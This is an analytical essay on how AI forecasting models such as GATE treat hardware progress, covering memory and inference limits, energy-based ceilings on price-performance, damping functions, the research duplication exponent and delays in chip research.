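Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 comes close to a controlled experiment on memory. The two chips have the same processor die and the same FLOP per second, but the H200 has more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

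ALLPCB gives doubling times of 4.1 years for memory bandwidth and 2.3 years for computing speed. A Stanford course calculator, which draws on newer Epoch AI data, has bandwidth growing faster, at 28 percent a year, and links between chips at 35 percent. The gap between computing speed and bandwidth is smaller after accounting for shorter numbers, since a 4-bit number also takes half as long to read as an 8-bit one. Nvidia's B200 can do 4.5 times as many operations per second as the H100 if each uses its shortest format, but only 2.3 times as many at equal number length. Its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high, at 8 terabytes per second according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so memory kept up with computing speed at equal number length.

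Links between chips matter because large models do not fit on one chip. An H100 has fast links to seven others, while a GB200 or GB300 system connects 72 chips. In tests by SemiAnalysis, GB300 systems achieved up to 65 times the performance of H100s with the same number format. That is the most favourable case, and the gain depends on how fast each user needs a reply, but it is far larger than a comparison of peak FLOP would suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports from a November 2026 conference that computing speed is still growing faster than communication speed, so faster chips do not bring proportional gains.

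Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index tries to include these limits. Li (2026) introduced it in November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once for AI agents, which work through long tasks with a large amount of text already in memory. Each request involves 262,000 stored tokens and about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this index, a GB300 is worth eight H200s. Epoch AI's figures imply that it costs roughly one and a half times as much as an H100, so it offers perhaps five times as much inference per dollar, compared with 2.3 times as much peak performance.

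The index has also risen faster than peak FLOP across all the AI chips sold. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI attributes most of the gap to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which in mid-2026 provided about 73 percent of the inference capacity but only 50 percent of the peak computing capacity. However, the index is a theoretical estimate, and when Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Epoch AI expects inference per GPU to rise only 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, after the eightfold rise in the previous step.

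These limits matter less for training, in which a chip can process a lot of text each time it reads the parameters. But training still typically uses only 35 to 50 percent of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, and as little as 10 to 20 percent when poorly optimised, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. A forecaster who uses peak FLOP for H has to count improvements in this share as software progress or leave them out.

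### Can one exponent describe this record?

The record is consistent with the smooth decline in the growth rate that GATE and the Full Takeoff Model assume, but only because the decline they predict is small. If research spending grew by 5 percent a year while chips became 37 times as efficient, the growth rate in both models would fall by about a fifth over the nine years, which is too little to detect given the width of Epoch AI's confidence interval. The apparent acceleration from 28 to 40 percent fits the models less well. With GATE's λ of 0.14, research spending would have had to rise about thirteenfold to cause it, even with no fishing-out.

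For the longer history, a break in the mid-2000s is more convincing than a smooth decline. Dennard scaling ended at a particular time for a known physical reason, and progress slowed afterwards. Fitting a constant φ across such a break treats a one-time drop in growth as a continuing decline. Suppose that growth halved, from 52 to 26 percent a year, while research spending stayed constant and efficiency rose a thousandfold. The fitted φ would be 0.1. With that φ, the forecast for the next ten years is a tenfold improvement, compared with 13-fold if growth slowed no further. Over thirty years, the forecasts would be 320-fold and 2,400-fold.

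A series of one-off gains describes AI chip progress since 2016 better than a smooth slowdown or a single break does. Matrix units and shorter number formats account for a factor of about 20 in the 800-fold increase in operations per second, or nearly half of the increase counted in doublings. If such gains ran out while efficiency rose another tenfold, and its growth fell from 40 percent to an underlying 22 percent, a φ fitted to the transition would be about 0.26, more than three times GATE's default. A φ fitted before the transition would be close to zero, and the value of 0.26 would be too high afterwards, when growth could no longer fall from losing these gains.

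The objection to this view is that chip progress has always consisted of one-off gains. In the 2000s and 2010s, manufacturers stretched the silicon crystal to help current flow, changed the insulating material to reduce leakage, and raised part of the transistor into a fin to control it better. Each step could be taken only once, but together they kept progress going, and research spending paid for finding the next one. A single exponent can summarise many small steps reasonably well, but it does worse with a few large ones whose limits are known in advance. For example, a number cannot be shorter than one bit, and matrix units cannot fill more than the whole chip.

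A modeller could handle this by separating the gains from shorter numbers from the rest of H, capping them at a further factor of 4, and applying φ only to what remains. The starting growth rate would then matter much more over ten years than the correction to φ suggested earlier. With GATE's default φ and constant research spending, chips become 33 times as efficient in that time if growth starts at the recent 40 percent, but only about 8 times as efficient if it starts at the underlying 22 percent.

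## Physical limits as a ceiling on price-performance

In GATE's research equation, hardware efficiency keeps rising as long as someone funds research, even past physical limits. Epoch AI therefore caps efficiency at H-max, which defaults to 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, or 100,000 times the starting value. Progress slows as chips approach this ceiling, and over the next two decades, how GATE slows progress matters more than the ceiling's exact value.

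### From joules to dollars

Epoch AI calculates H-max with a procedure that Davidson proposed, which treats electricity as the one cost that better manufacturing can never remove. The appendix to *GATE* gives the steps:

1. The best possible chip of the conventional kind performs about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule of energy.
2. Electricity falls from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 1 cent. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules.
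3. Multiplying the two gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP per dollar, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^24.
4. Spreading the cost over ten years gives 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar.

Users can choose any value from 10^21 to 10^25. Epoch AI made the range this wide partly because some other bottleneck may stop progress before energy efficiency and energy prices both reach their best values.

Better chips account for only part of the 100,000-fold gap between today's chips and the ceiling. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. If the chip were free, a dollar spent on electricity over ten years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, would buy about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per year. Making chips almost free therefore contributes a factor of 5. Better energy efficiency contributes about 200, shorter numbers 16 and cheaper electricity 10. The unrounded factors multiply to about 170,000. GATE attributes the whole gap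 to chip research, although chip designers don't control the price of electricity.

### How efficient silicon can become

The figure of 5 × 10^15 comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). CMOS is the type of circuit that almost all processors use. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu start from a law of physics and then add the extra energy that a working chip needs in practice.

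The law is Landauer's principle. An ordinary logic gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so nobody can work out the inputs from the output. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that losing a bit of information in this way must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. (The paper prints 4 × 10^-21, which is k × T without the ln 2, but its other uncertainties are much larger.)

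A transistor that used so little energy would often flip by accident, because random thermal motion would disturb it. Ho and colleagues think reliable switching needs 10 to 100 times more energy, and adopt a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. Switching a gate in a modern chip takes at least 10^-16 joules.

They next estimate how many transistors must switch for each operation. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum is 30 switches per operation. Real chips also need transistors to control the work and move data. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, that is about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The upper estimate is therefore 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation.

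Earlier studies of the limit mostly stopped at the transistors. Ho and colleagues add the wires between them, which already used about half of a processor's switching energy in 2004. Charging and discharging the wires costs:

energy per operation = C × L × N × V²

C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation and V is the voltage. Capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, but the paper allows for a tenfold reduction. It expects wires to shorten along with transistors, from about 240 nanometres per transistor today to between 12.5 and 190 nanometres. For voltage it uses 0.1 to 0.6 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its current would then be only about four times stronger when on than when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

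At the midpoint of every range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, which would allow 10^16 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. This is lower partly because a high energy value for either the transistors or the wires makes the whole chip inefficient. Their estimate leaves out leakage, which modern transistor designs have made very small.

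In a web summary of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that energy efficiency can improve about 200-fold over the H100, with a range of 50- to 1,000-fold. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of about five in either direction. The energy efficiency of GPUs has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, GPUs would reach a 200-fold improvement in about 21 years, or by the mid-2040s. A limit five times higher or lower would change that date by only about six years.

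### The wrong number of bits

GATE's starting value of 10^18 is for 16-bit operations, but its ceiling is for 4-bit ones, which take less energy. With the simplest method of multiplication, each bit of one number is multiplied by each bit of the other, so a 16-bit multiplication takes 16 times as many steps as a 4-bit one. This puts the limit for 16-bit operations at about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The appendix to *GATE* gives this figure but uses the 4-bit limit in its next calculation. With the 16-bit limit, the ceiling would be about 10^22, ten thousand times the starting value instead of a hundred thousand.

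The correction might be smaller than 16-fold. On today's chips, halving the length of numbers only doubles the speed, so 4-bit operations would run 4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. If energy use per operation followed the same pattern at the limit, the 16-bit ceiling would be about 4 × 10^22. This assumption seems optimistic for a chip that spends much of its energy on multiplying, but moving data takes energy roughly in proportion to the number of bits.

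### When chips cost more than power

Electricity is a minor cost today. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its purchase price. Electricity can set the limit on price-performance only if chips become very cheap relative to the cost of the power they use.

At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 700 watts, as an H100 does, uses about $600 of electricity in ten years. The chip would have to cost well under $600 for electricity to be the main expense. If it reached the 16-bit efficiency limit but still cost $30,000, hardware efficiency would stop at about 2 × 10^20, or 200 times today's level, which is below the bottom of GATE's range. Lowering the voltage to save energy makes it harder to bring the hardware cost below the electricity cost, because it also slows the transistors, so the buyer needs more silicon to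 do the same work.

An older estimate suggests that chips could reach their maximum speed before energy matters much. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* explains most past progress by transistor size and the number of cores, and predicts that GPUs will stop improving between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further. The fastest GPUs would then perform 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second with 32-bit numbers. At the energy limit of Ho and colleagues, a chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second would draw only about 14 watts and use around $12 of electricity in ten years, probably less than the chip's price.

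The ten-year period, which affects the ceiling, is also questionable because it conflicts with the rest of the model. In GATE, 30 percent of computing hardware is lost each year, which implies an average life of 3.3 years. If a dollar pays for a fixed total amount of computation, using it up in 3.3 years instead of ten triples the computation per year. The table shows how much each choice matters.

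| Assumptions | Ceiling (FLOP per year per dollar) |
|---|---|
| GATE's default before rounding: 4-bit, 1-cent electricity, ten years | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 16-bit, otherwise as the default | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit, costs spread over 3.3 years | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit, electricity stays at 10 cents | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 16-bit, a 700-watt chip still costs $30,000 | 2 × 10^20 |

For conventional silicon, 10^22 is a more consistent default ceiling than 10^23. At today's electricity price, the ceiling is close to 10^21, which Epoch AI treats as the pessimistic end of its range.

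### Chips that are not conventional silicon

H-max describes one technology, and research could lead to another. Ho and colleagues exclude chips that compute with analogue signals, carry data by light, process data inside the memory or use carbon nanotubes as wires. They also exclude reversible computing, which may have the most room for improvement. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so Landauer's minimum does not apply, and it can recover much of the energy stored in its transistors and wires. Engineers would have to substantially redesign chips to get the signal timing right, and nobody has shown that such chips would be cheap.

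Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the maximum energy efficiency of any irreversible chip. An 8-bit operation turns two numbers into one, which erases eight bits, and Forethought allows two more erasures for intermediate steps. At Landauer's minimum energy per erasure, ten erasures per operation would allow 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, more than a million times today's efficiency. In GATE's formula, this gives a ceiling of about 10^27, a hundred times the top of the suggested range.

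The estimate is very generous to irreversible chips. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a 4-bit multiplier switches at least 30 transistors, and an 8-bit one would switch about four times as many. Erasing only ten bits per operation would require most of those steps to be reversible. Still, the estimate shows that the ceiling for silicon is far below the limit set by physics. A forecaster who expects trillions of dollars of research over several decades has some reason to choose a ceiling above 10^22, because part of that money would go to replacing silicon. Progress over the next two decades probably depends on silicon, since a new kind of chip would have to compete on price with an industry that has been improving for more than sixty years.

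### Slowing down from the start

GATE does not let chips improve at full speed until they hit the ceiling. It multiplies the growth rate from the research equation by a damping function:

damping = (log H-max − log H) / (log H-max − log H₀)

The damping function is the share of the original distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. With the default values, that distance is five orders of magnitude, so the function equals 1 at the start, 0.8 after chips have become ten times as efficient, and 0.6 after a hundredfold gain. H approaches H-max but never reaches it.

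The slowdown begins immediately, even though the ceiling is five orders of magnitude away. In the default model, damping reduces the growth rate by 20 percent after the first tenfold gain, slightly more than fishing-out does. A closer ceiling strengthens the damping, so with a ceiling of 10^21 the same gain reduces the growth rate by a third.

If the underlying growth rate, g, stays constant, the equation has a simple solution. Let D be the natural logarithm of H-max / H₀, which is 11.5 by default. The remaining distance then shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, as a radioactive material does when it decays:

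H(t) = H₀ × (H-max / H₀)^(1 − e^(−g × t / D))

With g at 27.5 percent, g / D is 2.4 percent a year, so half of the distance remains after 29 years. The table gives the improvement in hardware efficiency for several ceilings, at underlying growth of 27.5 percent and at three times that rate.

| Ceiling | 10 years, 27.5% | 20 years, 27.5% | 10 years, tripled | 20 years, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
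| 10^21 | 9.7-fold | 44-fold | 120-fold | 530-fold |
| 10^22 | 10.8-fold | 63-fold | 230-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 10^23 | 11.5-fold | 79-fold | 360-fold | 6,400-fold |
| 10^25 | 12.5-fold | 106-fold | 640-fold | 31,000-fold |
| No ceiling | 15.6-fold | 245-fold | 3,800-fold | 15-million-fold |

At the ordinary growth rate, raising the ceiling from 10^21 to 10^25 increases the ten-year gain by less than a third. Correcting the number of bits, which lowers the ceiling from 10^23 to 10^22, reduces the gain by only 6 percent over ten years and about 20 percent over twenty. But if the growth rate triples, the twenty-year gain is almost 60 times as large with the highest ceiling as with the lowest. Tripling the growth rate would take about 2,600 times the research budget with GATE's default λ, or 16 times with λ = 0.4, so the ceiling matters most to forecasters who think chip research can put a lot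 of money to use quickly.

These figures don't include fishing-out. When the model includes both fishing-out and the default ceiling, and research spending stays constant, chips become about 9.5 times as efficient in ten years, compared with 12 times without a ceiling.

### Other ways to impose a limit

The simplest alternative is a hard cap, under which chips improve at the normal rate until they reach H-max and then stop. At 27.5 percent a year, they reach a ceiling of 10^21 in 25 years and one of 10^23 in 42 years. A hard cap in this range therefore does not affect the first two decades, and price-performance rises 245-fold in twenty years. With GATE's damping and the same 10^23 ceiling, it rises 79-fold. The threefold difference comes entirely from the shape of the damping function, which *GATE* supports only with the general point that progress should slow near a limit.

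The energy limit by itself seems to favour a model closer to a hard cap. While electricity is a tenth of the cost of computing, hardware prices can keep falling even if energy efficiency stalls, so price-performance would slow noticeably only once electricity became a large part of the cost. But chips run into many smaller obstacles long before Landauer's limit. Dennard scaling, for example, ended when chips were still thousands of times less efficient than the best design that Ho and colleagues consider possible. Gradual damping may describe the combined effect of such obstacles better than a sudden stop. However, these obstacles also affected the historical data used to estimate φ, so a model that combines damping with that estimate may count some of the slowdown twice.

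Another problem is that the damping function depends on when the simulation begins, because it equals 1 in whichever year the modeller chooses to start. Suppose hardware efficiency rose by a steady 27.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2025, a total gain of 245-fold. A modeller who started GATE's damping function in 2005 with that growth rate and the same 10^23 ceiling would have predicted a gain of only 110-fold, with growth slowing to 20 percent a year by 2025. Epoch AI's GPU data show no such slowdown.

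The same thing can happen in future versions of the model. By 2035, the default damping reduces growth from 27.5 percent to about 22 percent. Restarting the simulation that year resets the damping function to 1, so keeping the old growth rate removes the slowdown. The new forecast will continue the old one only if the user enters 22 percent as the starting rate.

The Full Takeoff Model also slows progress gradually, by shrinking the exponent on accumulated research. If the exponent shrinks in proportion to the orders of magnitude of improvement left before the physical limit, the effect is almost the same as in GATE. With constant research spending and GATE's default values, the ten-year gain is 9.4-fold, compared with 9.5-fold under GATE's method. The results differ more over longer periods because research in GATE gets harder only as chips improve. In the Full Takeoff Model, the stock of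 past research keeps growing even when chips barely improve, so each further year of constant spending adds a smaller percentage to it.

### A limit on total computation

H-max limits how much computation a dollar buys, but a rich enough world could still buy any amount. GATE therefore also limits the total computation of all AI chips. It does so because almost all the energy a chip uses turns into heat, and the Earth can get rid of only so much heat without warming.

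Epoch AI estimates that the Earth radiates about 5 × 10^24 joules a year into space and assumes that computing could use 1 percent of that, or 5 × 10^22 joules. This is about 100 times the energy people use today. It equals roughly 3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, similar to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Multiplying this energy by the efficiency limit of Ho and colleagues gives about 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year. Users can change this value to anything from about 9 × 10^34, which assumes less efficient chips and today's energy supply, to 5 × 10^41, which assumes more efficient chips and all the energy the Earth radiates.

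The model applies the limit, C_L, to the stock of computing hardware, Q:

usable computation = Q / (1 + Q / C_L)

If chips could perform 2 × 10^37 FLOP per year, a tenth of the limit C_L, about 9 percent of their capacity would go unused. If their capacity equaled C_L, half would go unused. Buying ten times as many chips would then raise usable computation to only 91 percent of C_L.

Compute in GATE is unlikely to reach the heat limit unless AI has already made the world much richer. Even with hardware efficiency at its 10^23 ceiling, maintaining a stock of 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year would cost about $600 trillion a year, more than five times current world output, because 30 percent of the chips need replacing annually. Using solar power would also loosen the limit, since much of the sunlight the panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth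 could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now, and solar power in space about a billion times more than that.

A shortage of energy could affect AI development well before the heat limit does. The 2 × 10^38 figure assumes 4-bit operations. For 16-bit operations, Ho and colleagues calculate that the world's entire energy use in 2021 would support only about 10^35 FLOP, even with chips at the silicon limit. Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks with 2020 software would take a training run of 10^36 FLOP, which would use about seven years of the world's energy at the 2021 rate. Software that needed only one ten-thousandth as many physical operations would reduce this to about six hours.

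## What happens when research spending surges

With GATE's default values, increasing the chip research budget tenfold speeds up progress by only 38 percent. Three obstacles could make the response this weak. Teams working on the same problem at the same time repeat one another's work. Few people can do the research, so part of the extra money goes to higher pay instead of more researchers. And some steps cannot start until others finish, no matter how many engineers are available. GATE's duplication exponent, λ, combines the effects of duplication and pay, and the model has no delay between research spending and better chips.

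### The two factors in 0.14

*GATE* calculates λ by multiplying 0.4, which accounts for duplication among researchers, by 0.35, which accounts for how research labour responds to money. A tenfold budget therefore produces 10^0.35, or 2.2, times as much research labour. Adjusting for duplication reduces this multiplier to 2.2^0.4, or 1.38.

If the whole budget went on salaries, hiring 2.2 times as many people with ten times the money would mean paying each of them 4.5 times as much. This implies that a 1 percent rise in pay attracts only about 0.54 percent more researchers, which may be realistic for the first year of a boom but seems too pessimistic for a decade-long one. GATE's appendix gives no source for the 0.35. Its suggested range for λ runs from 0.0625 (0.25 for each factor, multiplied together) to 1, which assumes no duplication and no effect on pay. Epoch AI uses the same two factors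 for software research, although chip engineers and AI researchers work in different job markets.

Multiplying the factors hides that duplication depends mainly on how many people work on a problem, while the effect on pay depends on how quickly employers try to hire. If an industry grows tenfold over thirty years, universities have time to train engineers, but if it grows tenfold in a year, it has to recruit people who already have jobs. GATE applies the same exponent in both cases. It includes an extra cost for expanding the stock of chips quickly but not for expanding research quickly, so a low λ is its only protection against an unrealistic overnight surge in research spending.

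### The chess program behind 0.4

The figure of 0.4 comes from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers develop. When they propose a change to the code, a network of computers called Fishtest tests it by having the changed version play many games against the old one. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day, on the advice of a major contributor to the project.

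For output, they used 255 measurements of Stockfish's playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted gains in strength into gains in software efficiency by estimating how much extra computing time would have produced the same improvement. A gain of 143 points on Elo, the rating scale for chess players, counts as a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. They then fitted a version of the research equation that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, because a neural network added in 2020 made Stockfish much stronger at once.

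The best fit was λ = 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. If testing had no effect on progress, chance alone would produce evidence this strong only about 0.4 percent of the time. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data, it predicted the rest only slightly better than a model that ignored research.

The chess data were unusually useful because testing and progress did not rise together. By contrast, the correlation between research and productivity is 0.974 in the American data that Bloom and colleagues used. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data contain about as much information for separating λ from φ as three independent observations. Their estimate of λ for American productivity is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which is compatible with almost anything from no effect to strongly increasing returns.

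They also tried four other kinds of software, with one measurement of progress for each. The median estimates of λ ranged from 1.3 for linear programming, a method for solving planning problems, to 2.1 for programs that solve logic puzzles. But the 90 percent intervals were very wide, running from 0.3 to 6 for computer vision, so these results neither support nor contradict the chess estimate, the only precise one in the survey.

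Even the chess estimate of λ may not measure cause and effect. Volunteers may run more tests when someone has a promising idea. Some of the progress attributed to testing would then be due to the idea, and the estimate would be too high. If they test more when they are stuck, the estimate would be too low. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but found none.

### From chess to chips

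Chess research differs from chip research in ways that could raise or lower λ. Volunteers can test a small change to Stockfish quickly and in isolation, and thousands of computers can run such tests at once. A change to a chip factory's process can upset hundreds of other steps, which makes it harder to use extra people. On the other hand, managers at a chip company assign each problem to one team, while volunteers choose their own problems and may duplicate work. Rival chipmakers also repeat one another's work, though, since Intel, Samsung and TSMC each develop their manufacturing processes in secret.

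The chess data do at least include a large increase in research. Testing grew by 23 percent a year, or roughly tenfold over the whole period. Forecasters care about increases of about this size, though this one took a decade.

A more serious problem is that GATE treats the 0.4 as a response to human labour, although computers run the tests. Buying ten times as many tests does not require paying programmers more, so the discount of 0.35 for pay is misplaced if tests are the right comparison for chip research. Researchers may be the right comparison instead, but the study did not measure them.

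GATE also takes only λ from the chess study. The same fit gave a fishing-out exponent of 0.48, about six times GATE's value for chips. Borrowing only λ could be justified because how often people duplicate work may be similar across fields, while how quickly ideas run out depends on the technology. But that argument needs evidence from other fields, and the only precise estimate of λ is for chess.

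### How much of the money goes into pay

The best-known evidence on pay comes from Goolsbee's (1998) study of US government research spending, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* He points out that most research spending goes to salaries and that higher pay increases the number of scientists and engineers only slightly. Using wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, he finds that government research spending raises scientists' wages significantly, most of all in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

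The higher wages also affect companies that receive no government money. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on the journalist Virginia Postrel's website, quotes Goolsbee's example of electrical engineers. When government research raises their wages, computer manufacturers have to pay more for their own research. An AI boom could have the same effect on chip companies, because AI developers designing their own chips would compete with them for engineers.

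Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of research funding's effect may be 30 to 50 percent too high, which would put the true effect at 67 to 77 percent of those estimates. Read loosely, this means that a 1 percent increase in spending produces about 0.7 percent more research, twice the increase assumed in GATE. Multiplying this range by the chess estimate of 0.4 gives λ between 0.27 and 0.31.

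A tenfold surge would strain the job market far more than the changes in government budgets that Goolsbee studied, so GATE's 0.35 could still be right for the first few years. Over a longer period, the right value depends on how many more researchers universities train. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argues that American policy paid companies to want more scientists without checking whether universities would train more. An engineer needs about ten years of study after school to earn a doctorate. Someone who starts a degree because a chip boom has raised salaries will therefore contribute little for about a decade, although graduates from neighbouring fields can switch sooner.

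Higher pay transfers money to engineers, who can spend it on something else, whereas duplicated work uses up people's time. GATE subtracts the whole research budget from what the world can consume, so if much of a larger budget went into pay, the model would exaggerate how much consumption the world gives up for a surge, as well as the surge's price.

### Other estimates of duplication

The largest collection of evidence on λ comes from studies of whole economies. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined many published estimates of how the output of new knowledge responds to research resources. The average is about 0.2, which implies heavy duplication. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research by labour, as one would expect if extra money partly raises pay. They are lower in studies that cover only rich countries. Sequeira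 and Neves also find some publication bias, meaning that journals were more likely to publish certain results.

An average of 0.2 is close to GATE's 0.14, but it supports that figure less than it seems to. The studies differ in what they count as research and as knowledge. Some use patents, and Erdil and colleagues warn that a change in patent law can hide an effect of research. Errors in measuring research also tend to push estimates towards zero. If the 0.2 describes spending, it already includes the effect on pay. If it describes labour, multiplying by 0.35 would give only 0.07, near the bottom of GATE's range.

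The table applies each value to the tenfold budget from the earlier example. All rows use GATE's default for φ, growth of 27.5 percent before the surge, and no ceiling. An ordinary budget gives a 12-fold gain in every row.

| Basis for λ | λ | Growth rate multiplied by | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in GATE | 0.0625 | 1.15 | 17-fold |
| GATE's default | 0.14 | 1.38 | 28-fold |
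| Average in Sequeira and Neves | 0.2 | 1.58 | 43-fold |
| Chess estimate with Goolsbee's correction for pay | 0.27 to 0.31 | 1.9 to 2.0 | 75- to 106-fold |
| Chess estimate without a correction for pay | 0.4 | 2.5 | 250-fold |

In the web version of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, users can set the exponent, which is labeled "parallelization penalty". A lower number means a stronger penalty. The forum post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* compares values of 0.7 and 0.1. With Davidson's best-guess settings, full automation arrives in 2040 at 0.7 and about five years later at 0.1. With aggressive settings, it arrives in 2027 at 0.7 and only two years later at 0.1, because a short forecast leaves less time for slower research to matter.

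Davidson's research input is work, not money, so the 0.7 corresponds to GATE's 0.4, not its 0.14. The runs may not have kept "all else equal." If they left the exponent on accumulated research unchanged, lowering the penalty setting from 0.7 to 0.1 also cut the long-run returns to a seventh, and the five-year figure would overstate the effect of duplication alone.

### How long chip research takes

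None of these exponents accounts for the delay between research spending and better hardware. The delay is shortest for new designs that use an existing manufacturing process. Google took about 15 months to design its first AI chip, the TPU, and install it in data centres, where it was running by 2015. It saved time by building a fairly simple chip with a manufacturing process that was already several years old. General-purpose processors take longer. AMD began work on its Zen design in 2012 and sold the first Zen processors in 2017.

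New manufacturing processes take longer still, partly because experiments are slow. A wafer spends roughly three months in a leading factory before engineers can test the finished chips. They can test some steps separately and run many wafers at once, but if each complete run depends on the result of the last, eight runs take about two years. A larger budget pays for more wafers in each run but does little to shorten the run.

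The transistor with a raised fin shows how long an idea can take to reach the market. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were developing it in the late 1990s with American defence funding. In 2012, Intel sold the first processors that used it.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than thirty years to develop. EUV machines print circuits with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used, which allows narrower lines. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first images in 1986. In 1997, Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium to develop the technique with American national laboratories. ASML delivered its first prototype machines in 2006, and by 2019 TSMC and Samsung were using EUV to make chips in volume.

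Much of the delay in extreme ultraviolet lithography came from problems that engineers had to solve in order. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machines need a vacuum and extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser, and for years it was far too dim. Until it was bright enough, engineers could not test how the other parts performed at factory speed.

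EUV is also a rare example of customers trying to buy faster progress. In July 2012, Intel agreed to invest in ASML and contribute €829 million to its research, hoping to bring forward EUV and larger wafers by up to two years. TSMC and Samsung joined soon afterwards, raising the research contributions to about €1.4 billion over five years. Each year's share was equivalent to almost half of ASML's 2011 research budget of about €590 million. EUV still took another seven years to reach volume production, and ASML suspended work on the larger wafers in 2013. Nobody knows how long EUV would have taken without the money, so we can't estimate λ from this episode. But it does show that a well-funded effort by the industry's largest companies could not eliminate the years of waiting.

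### A four-year delay

In *GATE*, research spending immediately raises the growth rate of hardware efficiency. Here we instead assume that extra research takes four years to affect the chips on sale. Four years is a rough compromise between the time needed for a quick redesign and the time needed for a new manufacturing process.

The frozen-budget formula from earlier needs only a small change. For the first four years, chips improve as they would have with the ordinary budget. For the remaining six, each year of research counts as 1.38 ordinary years:

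4 + 6 × 1.38 = 12.3 ordinary years of research

Without the delay, the total is 13.8. The delay reduces the ten-year gain from 28-fold to 20-fold, so a dollar buys 28 percent less computation at the end of the decade.

With λ = 0.4, the delay reduces progress far more. The total falls from 25 ordinary years to 19, and the gain falls from 250-fold to 82-fold. A forecaster who thinks money speeds up research a lot therefore has more reason to worry about delays.

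In both cases, chips reach a given level of efficiency less than four years late, because ordinary progress continues during the wait. For any level that chips would have reached after the first four years of the surge, the lateness is:

4 × (1 − 1 / 10^λ) years

This is 1.1 years with λ = 0.14 and 2.4 years with λ = 0.4.

In practice, delays vary between projects. Suppose half of the extra research pays off after two years, as a new design might, and the other half after fifteen, as a new kind of transistor might. With λ = 0.14, the ten-year gain would be only 17-fold, because the fifteen-year projects would not have paid off yet.

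### Why a lower exponent cannot replace the delay

Replacing the delay with a lower λ of 0.089 gives the same result only at the ten-year mark, when a tenfold budget has produced a 20-fold gain in both versions.

| Assumptions | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary budget | 2.9-fold | 12-fold | 98-fold |
| Tenfold budget, λ = 0.14, no delay | 4.2-fold | 28-fold | 395-fold |
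| Tenfold budget, λ = 0.14, four-year delay | 2.9-fold | 20-fold | 303-fold |
| Tenfold budget, λ = 0.089, no delay | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 231-fold |

A delay postpones the benefit of extra research, while a lower exponent λ permanently reduces it. Using a lower λ in place of a delay therefore overestimates chip improvements at first and underestimates them later. If full automation arrives within four years, a research surge starting now would probably have almost no effect on the chips available by then, but a model with a low λ and no delay would predict a modest benefit.

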